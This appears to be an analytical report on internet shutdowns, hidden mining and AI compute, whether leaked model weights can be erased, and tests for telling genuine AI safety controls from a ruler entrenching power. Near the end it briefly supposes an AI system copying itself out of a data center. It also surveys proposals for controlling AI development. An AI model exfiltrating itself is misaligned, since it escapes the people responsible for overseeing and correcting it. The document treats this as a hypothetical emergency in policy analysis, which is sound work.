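Access Now, a digital rights group, publishes the best-known annual count of internet shutdowns. It recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance*). Armed conflict led to 125 of them and protests to 64. Governments and armed groups also cut off satellite internet 14 times in seven countries, up from four times in 2024.

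Access Now defines a shutdown as an intentional disruption of more than an hour that makes the internet or electronic communications "inaccessible or effectively unusable" for a particular population or place. The definition includes slowing the internet and blocking platforms such as WhatsApp, but not blocking news sites.

Access Now counts a series of outages with the same cause and perpetrator as one shutdown, so its totals reflect the number of decisions more than the time lost. This helps explain why it attributes only 17 domestic shutdowns to Russian authorities in 2025. Iran had 11 and Myanmar 95. When countries are ranked by days instead of incidents, China comes first because of one very long shutdown (Internet Society, 2026).

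### Whether shutdowns weaken protest

Most research finds that protests continue through a shutdown and often change form. *Media Disruption and Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2014) found that demonstrations in Cairo spread to more places the day after the cutoff. Hassanpour argued that people who could no longer follow events from home went out to learn what was happening. *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019), a study of Indian states, found that shutdowns tended to accompany more violent protest, perhaps because a riot takes less coordination than a peaceful march.

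These studies probably make shutdowns look less effective than they are. Governments cut the internet when they expect the largest protests, so protest on those days would be high anyway. The effects of a shutdown are also hard to separate from those of the violence that often accompanies it. Gohdes found in *Pulling the Plug* (2015) that Syria's government killed more people during network disruptions. Iran's protests of January 2026 died down during the shutdown, but rights monitors had confirmed 7,002 deaths by February 12, and fear of being shot may explain the decline better than the loss of internet access. The Internet Society, which campaigns against shutdowns, claims in *Internet Shutdowns* (2026) that there is no evidence they achieve their goals. But the literature is small and difficult, and the claim overlooks that shutdowns probably help governments keep pictures of killings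 from getting out.

### How a domestic network makes a long shutdown affordable

Estimates of the cost of Iran's second shutdown differ widely. IODA cites about $40 million a day, while Dovhaniuk's *Internet restored in Iran, but with restrictions* puts losses at more than $6 million a day. Over 86 days, these rates come to about $3.4 billion and $500 million. The lower figure may cover only some companies.

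A domestic network reduces such losses because shops can still take card payments and hospitals can still reach their records. Suppose a complete blackout costs *C* a day, the domestic network preserves a fraction *f* of the lost activity, and the government is willing to bear a total loss of *L*. It can then keep the shutdown going for

*L* / ((1 − *f*) × *C*)

days. If *f* is 0.8, for illustration, the government can hold out five times as long as it could with no domestic network. The cases fit this pattern, since Egypt's shutdown lasted five days, Iran's January shutdown 17 and its second one 86. But three cases can't prove it, and the war gave Iran's government a reason to continue that Mubarak did not have.

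A government could also host approved AI models on its domestic network. Ministries, banks and the police could then keep using AI during an internet shutdown, while the public would lose access to every foreign chatbot.

### China's mining ban

Bitcoin miners run specialized computers that compete to solve a numerical puzzle. About every ten minutes, one miner wins and earns new coins. The speed at which the network solves these puzzles shows roughly how much computing power it has, but the machines' locations are harder to establish. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated them from the internet addresses of miners in a few large pools, which are groups that share their earnings.

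On May 21, 2021, a committee of China's State Council called for a crackdown on cryptocurrency mining, and provincial governments carried it out within weeks. On June 18, Sichuan's government told power companies to cut off electricity to 26 mining projects within two days. Officials worried about financial speculation and wasted electricity, and nothing suggests they saw miners as political opponents.

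| Month | China's estimated share of bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 76% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| May 2021 | 44% |
| June 2021 | 34% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

Most of the machines did stop. The Cambridge researchers found that worldwide mining power fell by 38 percent in June, a little less than China's share in May, and miners can't fake that figure. A determined Chinese government took about six weeks to switch off private computers on this scale.

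Many of the machines then moved abroad. The American share of worldwide mining rose from 17 percent in April to 35 percent in August, and Kazakhstan's more than doubled to 18 percent, partly because the worldwide total had fallen. That total was back near its May peak by the end of the year. The ban reduced computing in China but did not give the state any of the machines, so their owners were free to sell or ship them.

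China's recorded share of zero in July and August was almost certainly wrong. Its mining power in September was about 30 million trillion calculations a second. Reaching that level from zero in a month would have meant installing around 300,000 modern machines without officials noticing. The Cambridge researchers thought it more likely that many miners had kept running, used foreign proxy servers to hide their Chinese addresses, and stopped using them once the danger seemed to pass. The September figure may therefore leave out miners who were still hiding.

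At about 3.25 kilowatts each, 300,000 machines draw nearly a gigawatt. Chinese miners therefore seem to have hidden the use of almost as much electricity as Colossus 2, the largest AI site that Epoch AI tracks, uses for computing, though their machines were spread across many sites. Some miners had help from local officials, and a former party chief in Jiangxi province received a life sentence in 2023 for bribery and for abuses of power that included supporting a mining company. The revival was still under way in late 2025, when the industry tracker Hashrate Index put China's share of mining at 14 percent.

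### How far AI data centers resemble mining sites

Cryptocurrency mines and AI computing sites both use electricity for calculations and give off heat, so an inspector can look for either with power records and thermal cameras. The approximate figures below compare a good 2021 mining machine with a server containing eight H100s.

| | Mining machine | AI server |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 3 kW | 10 kW |
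| Cooling | Fans in a shed or container | Fans, or liquid in the densest new racks |
| Weight | 15 kg | 130 kg |
| Links to other machines | None needed | Very fast links, for training |
| Outside connection | Slow but constant | Little for training, more for serving users |
| Hardware value per kilowatt | $3,000 | $30,000 |

Miners can scatter their machines with almost no loss because each one works alone, but frontier AI training is impractical on scattered machines. It would therefore be much harder to hide than mining was, and a government could stop most of it by cutting the power to a few dozen large sites.

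Hidden inference is more realistic. Three of these servers could hold a copy of Kimi K3 and would draw about 30 kilowatts, less than many fast chargers for electric cars. If an opposition could hide as much power use as the Chinese miners apparently did, it could run nearly 800,000 H100s, or 4 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It would be unlikely to get that many chips, because a few companies own most of them, whereas thousands of small owners already had mining machines when China's ban began.

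Miners also had a financial reason to take the risk, because the bitcoin network pays anyone who solves a puzzle without identifying them. A hidden AI server earns nothing unless it has customers, and any of them might report it. But AI hardware is worth about ten times as much per kilowatt as mining hardware, so its owner has more to lose by leaving it idle and more reason to smuggle it out of the country.

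### Cutting off users and stopping the work

An internet shutdown would end a data center's service to the public but would not by itself stop a training run. Once engineers have copied the training data onto the site's own storage, the chips can finish the run without an outside connection as long as they have electricity, cooling and on-site staff. The shutdown would lock out remote engineers, though, and might prevent a cloud company from managing the site from its headquarters.

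Mining depends far more on a connection to the outside world. When Kazakhstan shut down its internet during protests in January 2022, worldwide mining power fell by more than a tenth, because miners who can't learn the result of the last round work on the wrong puzzle.

To stop AI work, a government has to cut the electricity, as Chinese provinces did to cryptocurrency mines, or send people into the building. Backup generators usually have enough fuel for a day or two, and sites with their own gas turbines could run for as long as they have gas. Cutting power to a few data centers would anger far fewer people than a national internet shutdown, which also hurts the ruler's own supporters.

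During a shutdown, an opposition party with its own servers could keep using a model inside its offices. It could also download a new one by satellite if nobody jammed the signal. The 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take about 31 hours at 100 megabits per second. But the party could not offer the model to voters. If officials allowed traffic only to and from addresses on a permitted list, they could cut off a single party by leaving its address off the list. The party's chips would keep running, and everyone else would stay online.

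## Whether copied model weights can be erased

An opposition party that downloaded Kimi K3 before an internet shutdown could keep using it in its offices, so a government might order everyone to delete such models. No government is known to have tried to erase a widely copied AI model. But governments and companies have tried to suppress other files since the early 1990s, and the results give some idea of what such an order could achieve.

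### Encryption software, DVD keys and gun designs

In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. The Senate was considering a resolution that supported requiring makers of secure communications equipment to give the government a way to read encrypted messages. In a 1996 court statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he explained that he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal, and that he gave PGP away so that it would spread widely. He feared that a future government could monitor its opponents' email so thoroughly that democratic challenge would be nearly impossible.

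Someone soon put PGP on the internet, and people could get it in London or Moscow, according to Reason's *Code Blues* (1994). American rules treated strong encryption as a weapon, so exporting it required a license. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and declined to charge anyone else over the posting, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996). By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, which a reader abroad could scan and turn back into working software. The publisher had asked the State Department whether the book needed a license and got no answer. In a separate case, the government had treated another printed book of encryption code as exempt but ruled that a floppy disk with essentially the same code was a defense article.

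DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, appeared in the fall of 1999. Film studios sent letters to websites that offered it, and some removed it. In January 2000 the studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans the distribution of tools for breaking copy protection. A judge ordered the magazine to take the program down, but it continued to link to other sites that had it, and by July it listed nearly 500. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), Judge Lewis Kaplan of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York banned the links too. The magazine argued that this was futile because the program was already everywhere. Kaplan admitted that the point troubled him, but he ruled that a court can stop one person from doing harm even if others continue.

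The next generation of discs used a system called AACS. In February 2007 a hobbyist found a 16-byte number that helped unlock most of them, and in April the system's licensing body began sending DMCA letters to sites that published it. When the news site Digg deleted posts containing the number on May 1, its users reposted it in large numbers, and Digg stopped deleting the posts the same day. Within days the number was on hundreds of thousands of pages, according to BetaNews' *AACS LA* (2007). Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) pointed out that the industry had failed to stop people from sharing films of more than a gigabyte, so it had no hope of stopping them from sharing 16 bytes.

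In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published plans for the Liberator, a 3D-printed pistol. People downloaded the plans more than 100,000 times in two days before the State Department demanded their removal under the same arms export rules it had applied to PGP. The group complied, but other sites still offer the plans.

| File | Legal tool | How fast it spread | Still available? | What suppression achieved |
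|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP, 1991 | Arms export rules | Abroad within a short time | Yes, in compatible successors | Three years of legal risk for its author |
| DeCSS, 1999 | DMCA | Nearly 500 links in nine months | Yes, and newer tools do the same job | Kept DVD copying out of mainstream products |
| AACS key, 2007 | DMCA | Hundreds of thousands of pages within days | Yes | Little, but new keys made it less useful |
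| Liberator plans, 2013 | Arms export rules | 100,000 downloads in two days | Yes | Made the files riskier to post or hold in some places |

### Partial successes

None of these files disappeared, but some became harder or riskier to use. American courts stopped 321 Studios from selling DVD-copying software in 2004 and RealNetworks in 2009. Many versions of Linux still leave out the standard DVD-decryption library because their makers fear lawsuits, so users have to install it themselves. That takes minutes for people who know what to look for, but others may never learn that the library exists.

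Export rules on encryption similarly failed to contain one free program, PGP, but did affect large companies, which had more to lose. PGP became the most widely used email encryption software, according to Stanford CIS's *Phil Zimmermann* (2002). American companies, however, shipped deliberately weakened encryption in products for foreign customers until the government relaxed the rules around 2000.

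Some governments also punish people for keeping a file. Since 2015, anyone in the Australian state of New South Wales who possesses digital blueprints for a printable gun without authorization has faced up to 14 years in prison. Such a law doesn't reveal hidden copies, but it gives holders a reason to delete theirs and makes those who keep one reluctant to share it.

The AACS licensing body also had a system that let manufacturers change the keys on new discs, which disabled the older player software that hackers had exploited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bit Player* (2007). The old key still unlocked old discs but became less useful with every new release. Hackers found the replacement key before the first discs that used it reached the shops, so the industry gained very little time. A ruler who controlled the development of new AI models could similarly make old ones less useful,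 but the opposition, unlike the hackers, could not find a replacement by examining a disc.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on February 24, 2023, and gave the weights only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted them on the message board 4chan as a torrent, in which each person who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. The set was about 220 gigabytes, some 14 billion times the size of the AACS key, but it still spread within days.

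Meta sent DMCA takedown requests to sites that hosted the leaked LLaMA weights or tools for downloading them, and GitHub removed at least one such tool. Complete copies were still easy to find on public sites years later, but the requests did make people more careful. University researchers who improved LLaMA published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to get the original weights elsewhere first. Companies mostly avoided LLaMA because its license banned commercial use. Meta released the next version openly in July 2023, which left little reason to pursue copies of the first.

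Downloads have grown enormously since then. Meta reported in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times, and Alibaba's Qwen family had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026. These totals don't measure how many copies survive, because a cloud server may fetch the same file every time it restarts, and many people try a model once and delete it. But even if only one download in 100,000 produced a copy that somebody kept, a billion downloads would leave 10,000 copies. Most would be of small models, because few people have the disk space or chips for the largest.

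Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 that would have banned the import of AI technology or intellectual property developed in China. The bill did not mention downloads, but many lawyers thought it would cover someone who downloaded a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. Deliberate violations could have brought up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. Congress has not passed the bill.

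The ban would have begun 180 days after the bill became law, giving everyone six months to download copies, as Zimmermann wanted Americans to do with encryption. It also covered imports and did not clearly apply to copies already on American servers. A ruler who wanted to erase models would need to ban possession as well, without warning. Hospitals, universities and large companies would probably obey such a ban, which would remove most of the copies on powerful hardware.

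### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have had more success against companies they could identify. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, has ordered several companies to delete models built with data they had obtained or used improperly. In 2021 it ordered Everalbum, a photo storage company, to destroy face recognition models trained on customers' pictures. The company had 90 days to comply and then had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury. The FTC imposed similar orders on the diet company WW in 2022 and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid in 2023. Rite Aid also had to tell outside companies to delete any of the data or models they had received.

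An inspector can't prove that no copy remains on a drive in someone's house. Orders to delete a model work because the company holding it has more to lose by disobeying than the model is worth. Its executives could go to prison for lying, any employee could report them, and the company can't openly sell a product it has sworn it destroyed. Everalbum also lost little by obeying, since it had already closed its photo service and said its newest face recognition model did not use customers' pictures. A company whose only valuable asset was the model would have a much stronger reason to cheat.

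Copyright law could justify similar orders against almost any AI developer. American judges can order the destruction of infringing copies, and in 2023 The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI models that incorporated its articles. Grogan notes that OpenAI has told the British government that training modern systems without copyrighted material would be "impossible". A ruler with a compliant court would therefore only need a friendly publisher to sue. But an order against the developer of an open-weight model would leave downloaded copies in place.

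### The arithmetic of survival

Suppose *N* copies of a model exist and the government finds and destroys each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The expected number of survivors is *N*(1 − *p*), and the chance that none survives is *p*ᴺ. With 10,000 copies and *p* at 0.999, the government would miss ten on average, and its chance of destroying them all would be about one in 22,000.

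This result depends heavily on assuming that the copies are destroyed independently. Suppose instead that some of the 10,000 copies are on a single hosting site, where one order has probability *p* = 0.999 of destroying them all and otherwise destroys none. If the other *m* copies are held separately elsewhere, the chance that no copy survives is *p*ᵐ⁺¹.

| Copies on one hosting site | Copies held separately | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
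|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 9,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 37% |
| 9,900 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 10 | 99.9% |

The expected number of surviving copies is ten in every row, but when all 10,000 copies are on one site, that average comes from a 0.1 percent chance that they all survive. Whether any copy survives therefore depends much more on the number of independent holders than on the number of copies.

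Most people get open-weight models from a few sites, mainly Hugging Face, an American company. Taking down such a site doesn't delete files already downloaded, but the site may have records of which accounts and internet addresses downloaded them. If there were a 10 percent chance that such records led the police to every copy, the chance of complete erasure would be at least 10 percent no matter how many copies existed. Torrents and drives passed from hand to hand avoid a central record, though anyone who joins a torrent can see the internet addresses of others sharing it.

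Governments usually find far less than 99.9 percent of what they try to seize. China apparently missed hundreds of thousands of mining machines despite their heavy power use, and a switched-off drive holding a model uses no power. If 100 holders each have an independent 10 percent chance of escaping detection, the chance of erasing every copy is about 0.00003. That is slightly lower than the chance with 10,000 holders who each have a 0.1 percent chance of escaping.

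One surviving copy is enough to make more. A terabyte fits on a drive that a traveler could carry in a pocket. But whoever holds the copy has to risk sharing it, and the people who need it have to find that person without leading the police there.

A government could also try to make surviving copies untrustworthy. One reader of the Princeton post wondered whether the industry could flood the web with fake AACS keys. A false key fails as soon as someone tries it, but a sabotaged model could work normally on most questions and mislead its users on a few. Altering a file changes its hash, a short string computed from its contents, so users can check a copy against the original's hash if that hash is public. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes long, so it would be about as hard to suppress as the AACS key.

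### Running a surviving copy

Someone who has copied a model's weights to a portable drive still needs a computer to run the model, and to run it at a useful speed, the computer has to hold the weights in fast memory. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up about a terabyte, which would fill 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A server with eight H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, costs roughly as much as a house and could hold the model with about 128 gigabytes left over for the text it is processing.

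An ordinary computer with enough memory could run the same model, but slowly. To produce each token, the machine has to read from memory all the weights that it uses for that token, so its speed can't exceed

memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

where the bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Grogan gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. At one byte per weight, it reads 37 gigabytes per token. A good server without AI chips might read 500 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 13 tokens per second, roughly a fast reading pace for one person. An H200 reads about 4,800 gigabytes per second, and a group of them can also answer many users at once by applying the weights to several requests each time it reads them.

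A newspaper could use a copied model to work slowly through a leaked archive on hardware that would not attract attention, but it would need AI servers to offer the model to its readers. It could also halve the memory needed by storing each weight in half a byte instead of one, which usually makes the answers only slightly worse. A model with 30 billion weights then takes up 15 gigabytes and fits on a graphics card for video games. A ruler could seize most of the large servers, which a few companies own, but confiscating gaming computers would mean searching millions of homes.

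### How quickly survivors fall behind

Epoch AI estimated in late 2024 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is about four months. Grogan argues that open models have already reached frontier performance. But in British and American hacking tests, Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack far less often than the strongest American models, which suggests that open models still trail at hacking.

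The gap stays small only because developers keep publishing new models. If a ruler stopped publication but continued to develop models in secret, the gap would grow by a month every month, so a four-month gap would reach 28 months after two years. In November 2026, someone 28 months behind would be using a model about as capable as the best ones of July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. Foreign developers might keep publishing, but people inside the country would have to smuggle in each new model.

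People can improve an old model without training a new one. Grogan notes that further training on particular tasks costs far less than the original training, and that a smaller model with more time to reason can outperform a larger one on some problems. Users can also connect a model to current documents to make up for its outdated knowledge. These methods would help less with cyber defense, because the government could also apply them to its newer models.

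### Closed weights

Closed models are far easier to erase than open ones. A developer may have thousands of copies of its weights on the servers that handle customers' requests, but one company controls them all, as in the last row of the table. An order to the company can remove every copy, and officials already know where to send it. If five companies each held a closed model and the government had a 99.9 percent chance of erasing each one, it would have a 99.5 percent chance of erasing all five.

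Good security makes it easier for a government to erase every copy of a model's weights. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, recommended that developers keep all copies of their weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and limit how many people can reach them. These measures help prevent theft by criminals and foreign spies, but they also leave a government fewer places to search and make it harder for employees to save a copy before officials arrive. A company could store an encrypted backup abroad, though export rules might forbid this, and the government could still force whoever held the key to hand it over.

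A ruler would probably want to take a closed model's weights before deleting them, because they are worth more than anything else on the developer's premises. Officials could copy the weights and then order the developer to destroy its own copies.

LLaMA's leak suggests that an employee who expected a seizure could publish closed weights, and that after a few days no one could reliably take them back. Criminals and hostile governments would also gain permanent access to the model, perhaps with few working safeguards. If the seizure turned out to be temporary, or a court reversed it, the employee would have caused lasting harm needlessly.

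## Telling a safety measure from an entrenching seizure

An employee thinking of publishing model weights before officials seize them has to guess why the officials want them. Judges, legislators and company directors have to make the same guess, often within days. They can infer little from the measure alone, because a ruler trying to entrench their power would want many of the same controls as people who sincerely want safer AI.

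### Why a sincere government might consolidate

AI developers that compete with each other risk falling behind if they are cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company relax its safeguards if a less careful rival was pulling ahead. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task.) A single project could set one list of danger signs that halt training, and no domestic competitor would gain by ignoring it.

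Governments are also better at keeping out spies. RAND defines five levels of security for model weights, and Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third. That level would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, while the top two are meant to stop foreign states. Some of the necessary steps are illegal for a company acting alone, since an American employer may not refuse to hire non-citizens unless the government requires it.

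Limits on training are easier to enforce at a few sites than at several hundred. They achieve little if one developer does not follow them.

### A national project, an allied project and a treaty

Hastings-Woodhouse asks what would make a centralized US project to develop AGI safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. An act of Congress would give a board of civilian experts the power to approve or stop each larger training run, and a supermajority would have to agree before a model moved to its next stage. One of her examples for the board is the agency that oversees safety at American nuclear weapons plants. It has up to five members, with no more than three from one party. A special inspector general could audit the project, and a separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe.

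These safeguards restrain the people building the model more than the government that owns it. The board would rule on technical safety but have no say in how the government used a finished model. Hastings-Woodhouse wants plans for dealing with "internal power grabs", but she leaves concentrated power in general outside her study, though she says it deserves serious consideration. She suggests that the project might tolerate a higher risk of concentrated power than of irreversibly losing control of an AI.

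Belfield prefers a partnership between the United States, its allies and the leading companies. The partnership would absorb rival projects without banning them. For a specified period, it would get the newest chips first, or eventually get all of them. Other developers could buy those chips once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. He estimates this might reduce the number of frontier projects from four to one. He calls that an additional concentration of power and wants Congress and the courts to oversee it.

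Belfield still considers the partnership harder to misuse than a company, and a company harder to misuse than a purely national project. Allies and companies would ask questions and could leave. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, officials hid much of the funding from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. But Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after consulting its partners, and he would put the machines in the United States under the protection of American security agencies. The Netherlands or Taiwan could leave and withhold supplies for the next generation of chips, but it could not take back the chips it had helped to pay for. Withdrawal would therefore be slow to restrain an American president who already has a powerful model.

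The most restrictive plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Police and intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use and informers.

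These limits would affect far more people than the licensing proposals. Training the Swiss universities' Apertus model took about six times the permitted number of operations, and Harvard's Kempner Institute has about 27 times the permitted number of unmonitored chips. The public could go on using existing models, but the 16 H100s allowed without monitoring have 1,280 gigabytes of memory and Kimi K3 takes up 1,400, so an opposition party could not legally run a full copy on its own AI chips without inspectors in the building.

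The United States and China would initially be the only members of the council that governs the treaty. Both would have to agree to any new policy, and either could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. These rules protect each government from the other, but they do much less for their citizens, because neither government has an obvious reason to use its veto to protect the other's domestic opposition.

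Scher and colleagues admit that central control of AI infrastructure, monitoring of training and tracking of researchers could all serve authoritarian ends. They think the present course is more dangerous because it might leave superintelligence in the hands of between one and ten people, while a halt would prevent anyone from having it. They also suggest multilateral controls, narrowly written powers and transparency. This is a good answer if a ruler needs superintelligence to become entrenched. But if existing models would be enough, the treaty would have helped the ruler by listing the country's chips and gathering them into known facilities.

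### Seven observable tests

Motives are hard to see, but outsiders can usually check some of the terms on which a government takes control:

1. Has the legislature authorized this kind of measure?
2. Can a court or another independent body examine the evidence for it?
3. Do officials apply the same rule to the ruler's allies and critics?
4. If officials pool compute, do several institutions control it, including some that the ruler did not appoint?
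5. Does control end on a set date, with compensation for the owners or the return of their property?
6. Can courts, opposition parties and researchers still use capable models and the chips to run them?
7. Is the government leaving the courts and the press alone while it acts?

A government worried about safety could meet most of these conditions by giving up some speed and secrecy, but meeting all of them would defeat the purpose of anyone trying to entrench their power.

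The three plans would have mixed results. Hastings-Woodhouse's board would get its authority from Congress, and if it copied the nuclear board's rule on party membership, the president's party could not fill every seat. Belfield's plan would help with access by letting licensed companies in member countries offer the partnership's models, but someone would decide who gets a license. The treaty has no end date, though the conditions for ending its restrictions might include years of successful research on controlling AI. Leaving the end date open is reasonable when nobody knows how long the danger will last, but whoever judges the conditions can prolong the restrictions.

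### The tests applied to seven cases

"Yes" means that the government met the condition, and a dash means that the test does not fit the case.

| Case | Legislature | Open evidence | Equal treatment | Shared control | End date and return | Access | Courts and press left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mills, 1952 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | – | Yes |
| Yandex, 2019–24 | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | No |
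| Anthropic blacklisting, 2026 | Disputed | Partly | Disputed | – | No | Yes | Partly |
| Anthropic export directive, 2026 | Unknown | No | Unknown | – | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Remote-access rule, 2026 | Disputed | Partly | Unknown | – | No | Yes | Partly |
| Klubradio, 2021 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Chinese mining ban, 2021 | No | No | Partly | – | Partly | – | No |

Several entries could change. No court has ruled on the export directive, and nobody can say whether officials would have treated a friendlier developer the same way until one reports a similar bypass. The remote-access rule is too new to show whether it is applied equally. Its headquarters test is politically neutral at home, but WilmerHale notes that the rule also lets BIS tell individual companies that they need a license, so equal treatment will depend on who receives those notices.

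The blacklisting gets a "yes" on access because the public, the opposition and the courts could all keep using Claude. But the designation has no end date, and National Law Review advises contractors to treat it as active until a court or the government changes it.

The three American cases from 2026 are each rated "partly" for courts and the press, and readers will disagree about that rating. The administration obeyed Judge Lin's injunction, but it also froze university grants over disfavored views and sanctioned the International Criminal Court.

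None of the seven governments clearly met the condition requiring an end date and return. Truman gave the mills back because the Supreme Court ruled against him, and the export directive had no known deadline, though it ended after 18 days. Only Yandex's owners permanently lost their title to a business. Anthropic kept its weights, the miners kept their machines and Klubradio kept broadcasting online, so watching only for confiscation would miss most of these cases.

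The cases differ most in how governments treated critics and whether a court could stop them. Counting the tests each case passes is misleading. China's mining ban passes none, yet there is no sign that officials saw miners as political opponents. Klubradio passes two, because parliament had enacted the law and judges examined the evidence, but the station, which was critical of the government, still lost its frequency over late paperwork. Unequal treatment of critics should therefore count for more than a missing statute, since a safety measure may require haste or secrecy but seldom requires exempting the ruler's allies.

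Attacks on the press are a weaker sign of an entrenching seizure in countries where they are routine. Hong Kong police raided the newspaper *Apple Daily* on June 17, 2021, one day before Sichuan ordered power companies to cut off cryptocurrency miners, and nothing connects the two. In such countries, a sudden increase in attacks is more informative than the usual level.

### How much one seizure should change an estimate

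Suppose that an observer thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a government is trying to entrench itself. Suppose also that governments seize independent compute in 60 percent of entrenchments and in 10 percent of other situations. All three numbers are invented, because nobody has a record of enough cases to estimate them. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of entrenchment after a seizure:

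(0.05 × 0.60) / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.24

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 imaginary governments. Fifty are entrenching themselves, and 30 of those seize compute. Of the 950 that are not, 95 also seize it. So 30 of the 125 seizures, or 24 percent, come from entrenchers. That is almost five times their 5 percent share of all the governments, but a seizure is still about three times as likely to have an innocent explanation as to be part of entrenchment.

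Now suppose the government also treats critics worse than allies and attacks the courts. Suppose too that each sign appears in 60 percent of entrenchments and 20 percent of other situations. How much the two signs raise the estimate depends on whether they are separate pieces of evidence.

| How the two signs relate | Probability of entrenchment |
|---|---|
| Independent of each other and of the seizure | 74% |
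| Always appear together | 49% |
| Accompany every seizure, whatever its motive | 24% |

Independence here means that, once we know whether a government is entrenching itself, seeing one sign does not change the chance of seeing another. Real signs are often not independent. Trump's post against Anthropic, Hegseth's post an hour later and the cancellations by federal agencies that followed all came from one decision, so an observer who counted them as three warnings would become far too confident. A missing end date adds little evidence because harmless measures often lack one too.

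### How the tests can mislead

A ruler who knows the tests can imitate good behavior by asking a loyal legislature for a law, appointing a board of respectable experts and renewing a one-year limit every year. A government with several legal powers can also keep trying. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observes that the government needed to win only one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. If entrenchers learned to hide unequal treatment so well that it showed in only 20 percent of their cases, the same rate as among other governments, we could no longer use it to tell them apart.

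Safeguards are harder to fake if the ruler has to give something up. Belfield describes chips that would begin a large training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. If an opposition party or a court held one of those keys, the ruler could not secretly start such a run on those chips. He might still threaten the keyholder or use older chips, and the keys would not necessarily stop him from running a model he already had. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to power, but still expects them to help, partly because a leader may never consider a takeover unless an easy opportunity appears. An attempt to remove the safeguards would also warn everyone else.

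An emergency can excuse a government for failing some of the tests. If an AI system is copying itself out of a data center, officials can't wait for a legislature to meet. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule for pausing a project, any technician could stop a training run immediately but would have to justify it to auditors, perhaps within an hour, and a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. A similar rule could require officials who seize a data center to explain themselves to a judge within days and get the legislature's approval within weeks. Failing a test on the first day would then be much weaker evidence of entrenchment than still failing it two months later.

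Claims of urgency should also be checked against the government's own timetable. When Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, he found an "urgent national security interest" that required immediate action, according to National Law Review. The Pentagon then allowed 180 days to remove the company's products. This schedule supports Lin's view that the Pentagon could have notified Anthropic first, but it does not prove that the danger was invented, because replacing software that a military depends on takes time.

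The tests also judge a measure by the government that adopts it, but later governments inherit the controls. If each new government had an independent 5 percent chance of trying to entrench itself, controls that lasted through six governments would have about a 26 percent chance of being held by at least one that tried. A treaty meant to last decades could easily outlast six governments.

The controls might also have to cover smaller computers over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given AI ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a limit of 16 H100s would have to drop below a single chip within three years to give the same protection. They consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable and want to restrict AI research partly to avoid it. If the research restrictions failed, whoever later ran the controls could use the same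 safety argument to justify that monitoring.

The most serious gap is that owners may comply without a seizure. In the example above, 40 percent of entrenchments involve no seizure, so an observer who sees none should lower the estimated probability of entrenchment from 5 percent to about 2.3 percent. If owners became so obedient that entrenchers seized compute only 10 percent of the time, as often as everyone else, observing a seizure, or not observing one, would not change the estimate.

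Recent American events show what compliance might look like, though none proves a plan for entrenchment. Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive after hearing from the government, and OpenAI limited the release of a model because two White House offices asked. The seven tests help little in such cases because officials may never issue an order to examine. The best evidence would be a list of government requests that AI companies had received and refused, but both companies and officials have reasons to keep it private.
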